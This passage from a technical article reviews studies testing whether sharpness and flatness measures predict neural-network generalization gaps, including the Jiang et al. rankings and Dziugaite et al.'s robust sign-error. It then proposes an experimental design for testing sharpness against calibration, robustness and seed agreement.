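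A third score uses conditional mutual information. It is the fraction by which knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger gap, once the values of some hyperparameters are known. Jiang and colleagues took the lowest value over all choices of up to two hyperparameters. If both networks are equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that orders 75% of pairs correctly scores 0.19, and one that orders 60% correctly scores 0.03.

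| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Lowest conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| Average-case sharpness relative to weight size | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.024 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

They concluded that sharpness measures were the most promising of the 40 or so they tried. The Fisher–Rao norm did poorly. Its $\Psi$ was hardly better than that of the training loss, which should have been useless for predicting the gap because training stopped when the loss reached 0.01. Small differences in the loss remained because checking the whole training set continually would have taken too much computation.

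Their sharpness measures also avoid much of the problem with confidence, because they are based on how far the weights can move before the training error exceeds 10%, and dividing all logits by a temperature doesn't change the error.

The effect of weight decay on sharpness differs between studies. Weight decay made networks sharper in Granziol's experiments and in most of those by Mason-Williams and colleagues. When Jiang and colleagues varied only weight decay, sharper networks tended to have larger generalization gaps, with a $\tau$ of 0.74 for worst-case sharpness relative to weight size and 0.55 for the Fisher–Rao norm. More weight decay usually narrowed the gap, so it must usually have made their networks flatter. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on confidence, so their fixed training loss is a likely reason for the difference, although the architectures and other settings also differed.

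The information score holds at most two of the seven hyperparameters fixed, so the rest can act as confounds. It also ignores direction, so a consistently wrong measure scores as well as a consistently right one.

### Testing for the worst case

An average error rate can hide a complete failure. A measure that predicts the wrong direction 5% of the time in nine situations and every time in a tenth has an average error of 14.5%. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a theory of generalisation should be judged by the situation where it predicts worst.

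They call each such situation an environment, meaning two settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4 with all else equal. If $C$ is the measure and $G$ the generalisation gap, the sign-error in an environment is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-\mathrm{sgn}(G'-G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C'-C)\bigr],$$

where the average is over random seeds. It is 0 if the measure always predicts the direction of the change and 1 if it never does. The robust sign-error is the highest value in any environment.

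"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 measures, including several based on flatness, on 10,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ten networks for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size. Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that for at least one pair of settings it predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap for every seed. One flatness measure, which accounts for weight size, worked well when depth changed from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and nearly all its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10. In a separate test of predicting the size of the generalization gap, the flatness measures were among the better ones.

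Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded differences that could be noise. With 10,000 test images, they kept a pair of networks only if their generalization gaps differed by about two percentage points or more. This left 328 of the 4,000 environments in which only width changed. A similar rule for single networks would discard the 0.1-point difference that completes the perfect ranking of accuracies on CIFAR-10.

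Both studies are now mainly of historical interest for flatness. They used plain convolutional networks without data augmentation. Jiang and colleagues had found that augmentation made it hard to reach a low training loss consistently. The studies therefore provide no evidence about augmentation, which had the largest effect on sharpness of any recipe in the matched-seed experiments. They also tested only the gap in accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues later used Kendall's correlation on corrupted images and found that its sign depended on the architecture and the measure. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

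### A fair test

A fair test would measure whether sharpness improves predictions of calibration, robustness and agreement when accuracy and training confidence are already known. Six recipes are too few, because detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 87 separate settings, not counting extra seeds of the same setting. A grid of three learning rates, two batch sizes, three strengths of weight decay, three SAM radii including zero, and training with or without augmentation gives 108 settings. With five seeds per setting, two architectures and two datasets, the experiment needs 2,160 networks, about as many as the main experiment of Jiang and colleagues.

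The researchers would save each network when its loss on clean training images first reaches a fixed value. They should use pilot runs to choose a value high enough for every training recipe to reach, since excluding networks that don't reach it would remove mostly those with strong regularisation. Dividing each network's logits by a temperature can then even out the small differences in loss that remain.

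The researchers would take all sharpness measurements on the same clean, correctly labeled images, moving the weights in both directions. They should choose one main measure in advance, because with dozens of measures and radii, some will correlate with almost anything. They should also include a measure based on training error, which temperature scaling can't change. Before the main test, they can check each measure by rescaling the layers of some trained networks in a way that leaves every prediction unchanged. A measure fails this check if its value changes.

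The test images would be split into three parts, one for fitting temperatures, one for measuring accuracy and one for measuring the outcomes. The outcomes are:

- ECE before and after temperature scaling
- corruption accuracy compared with what clean accuracy predicts, with noise reported separately
- disagreement between seeds of the same setting, divided by their average error rate

For each outcome, the researchers would fit one model that predicts it from accuracy, training confidence and architecture, and a second that adds sharpness. They would fit both models on all recipes but one, test them on the recipe left out, and repeat this for each recipe. They would then compute the sign-error for every pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, ignoring differences no larger than the noise between seeds.

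Sharpness would pass the test for a given outcome if it improved predictions for the recipes left out, had the same sign in both architectures, and had a sign-error below one half in every environment. If it improved predictions of ECE only before temperature scaling, it would be measuring overall confidence. Passing would not show whether flattening a network improves the outcome. To test that, researchers would train networks with and without SAM from the same seeds and compare only pairs that reached the same training loss and test accuracy. They would then check whether the pairs with the largest drop in sharpness also had the largest gains in the outcome.
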